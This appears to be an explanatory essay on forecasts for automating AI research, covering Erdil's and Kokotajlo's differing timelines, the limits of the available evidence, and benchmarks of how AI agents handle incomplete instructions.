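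Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil also gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

In a software-only explosion, AI would keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and roughly the same real-world data. Erdil's main doubt is that he doesn't think there is enough evidence that this feedback could continue through many rounds of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than not that it could. He expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once progress speeds up.

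Much of what people know about their jobs is unrecorded. Even so, if Kokotajlo is right, an AI could learn an unfamiliar job from a little experience, as a new employee does. If models still need a lot of data, somebody will have to collect it from each kind of work, and progress will be slower.

Erdil's earlier argument relied more directly on illegibility. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought common sense and acting independently would be harder for AI than mathematics or coding, and pointed to models' failures on simple tasks that depended on context. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he admitted that some of his predictions had been too cautious, especially about mathematics. But mathematics is legible even though it is difficult, so this mistake doesn't show he was wrong about work that depends on context.

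The available data isn't enough to settle the disagreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges in its report *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research. Nearly all the useful information comes from what companies choose to release.

### Will stronger models still need clear instructions?

Zheng and colleagues' view that ambiguity will outlast better models depends on the missing information being something a model can't work out for itself.

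AM-Bench provides some support for them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth when the instructions were incomplete. However, agents that stopped to ask questions got no answer, so the benchmark may have penalised models for being careful.

Pu and colleagues' method is a better test because it identifies incomplete instructions from which agents reliably produce the right result anyway. They found only 15 of these in one set of 233 incomplete instructions based on simulated office work, partly because the models often failed the tasks even with full instructions. Running the same prompts on the models of late 2026 would show how many of the gaps a stronger model can fill. Where those models still failed, researchers could give them the missing detail to see whether they had lacked information or ability.
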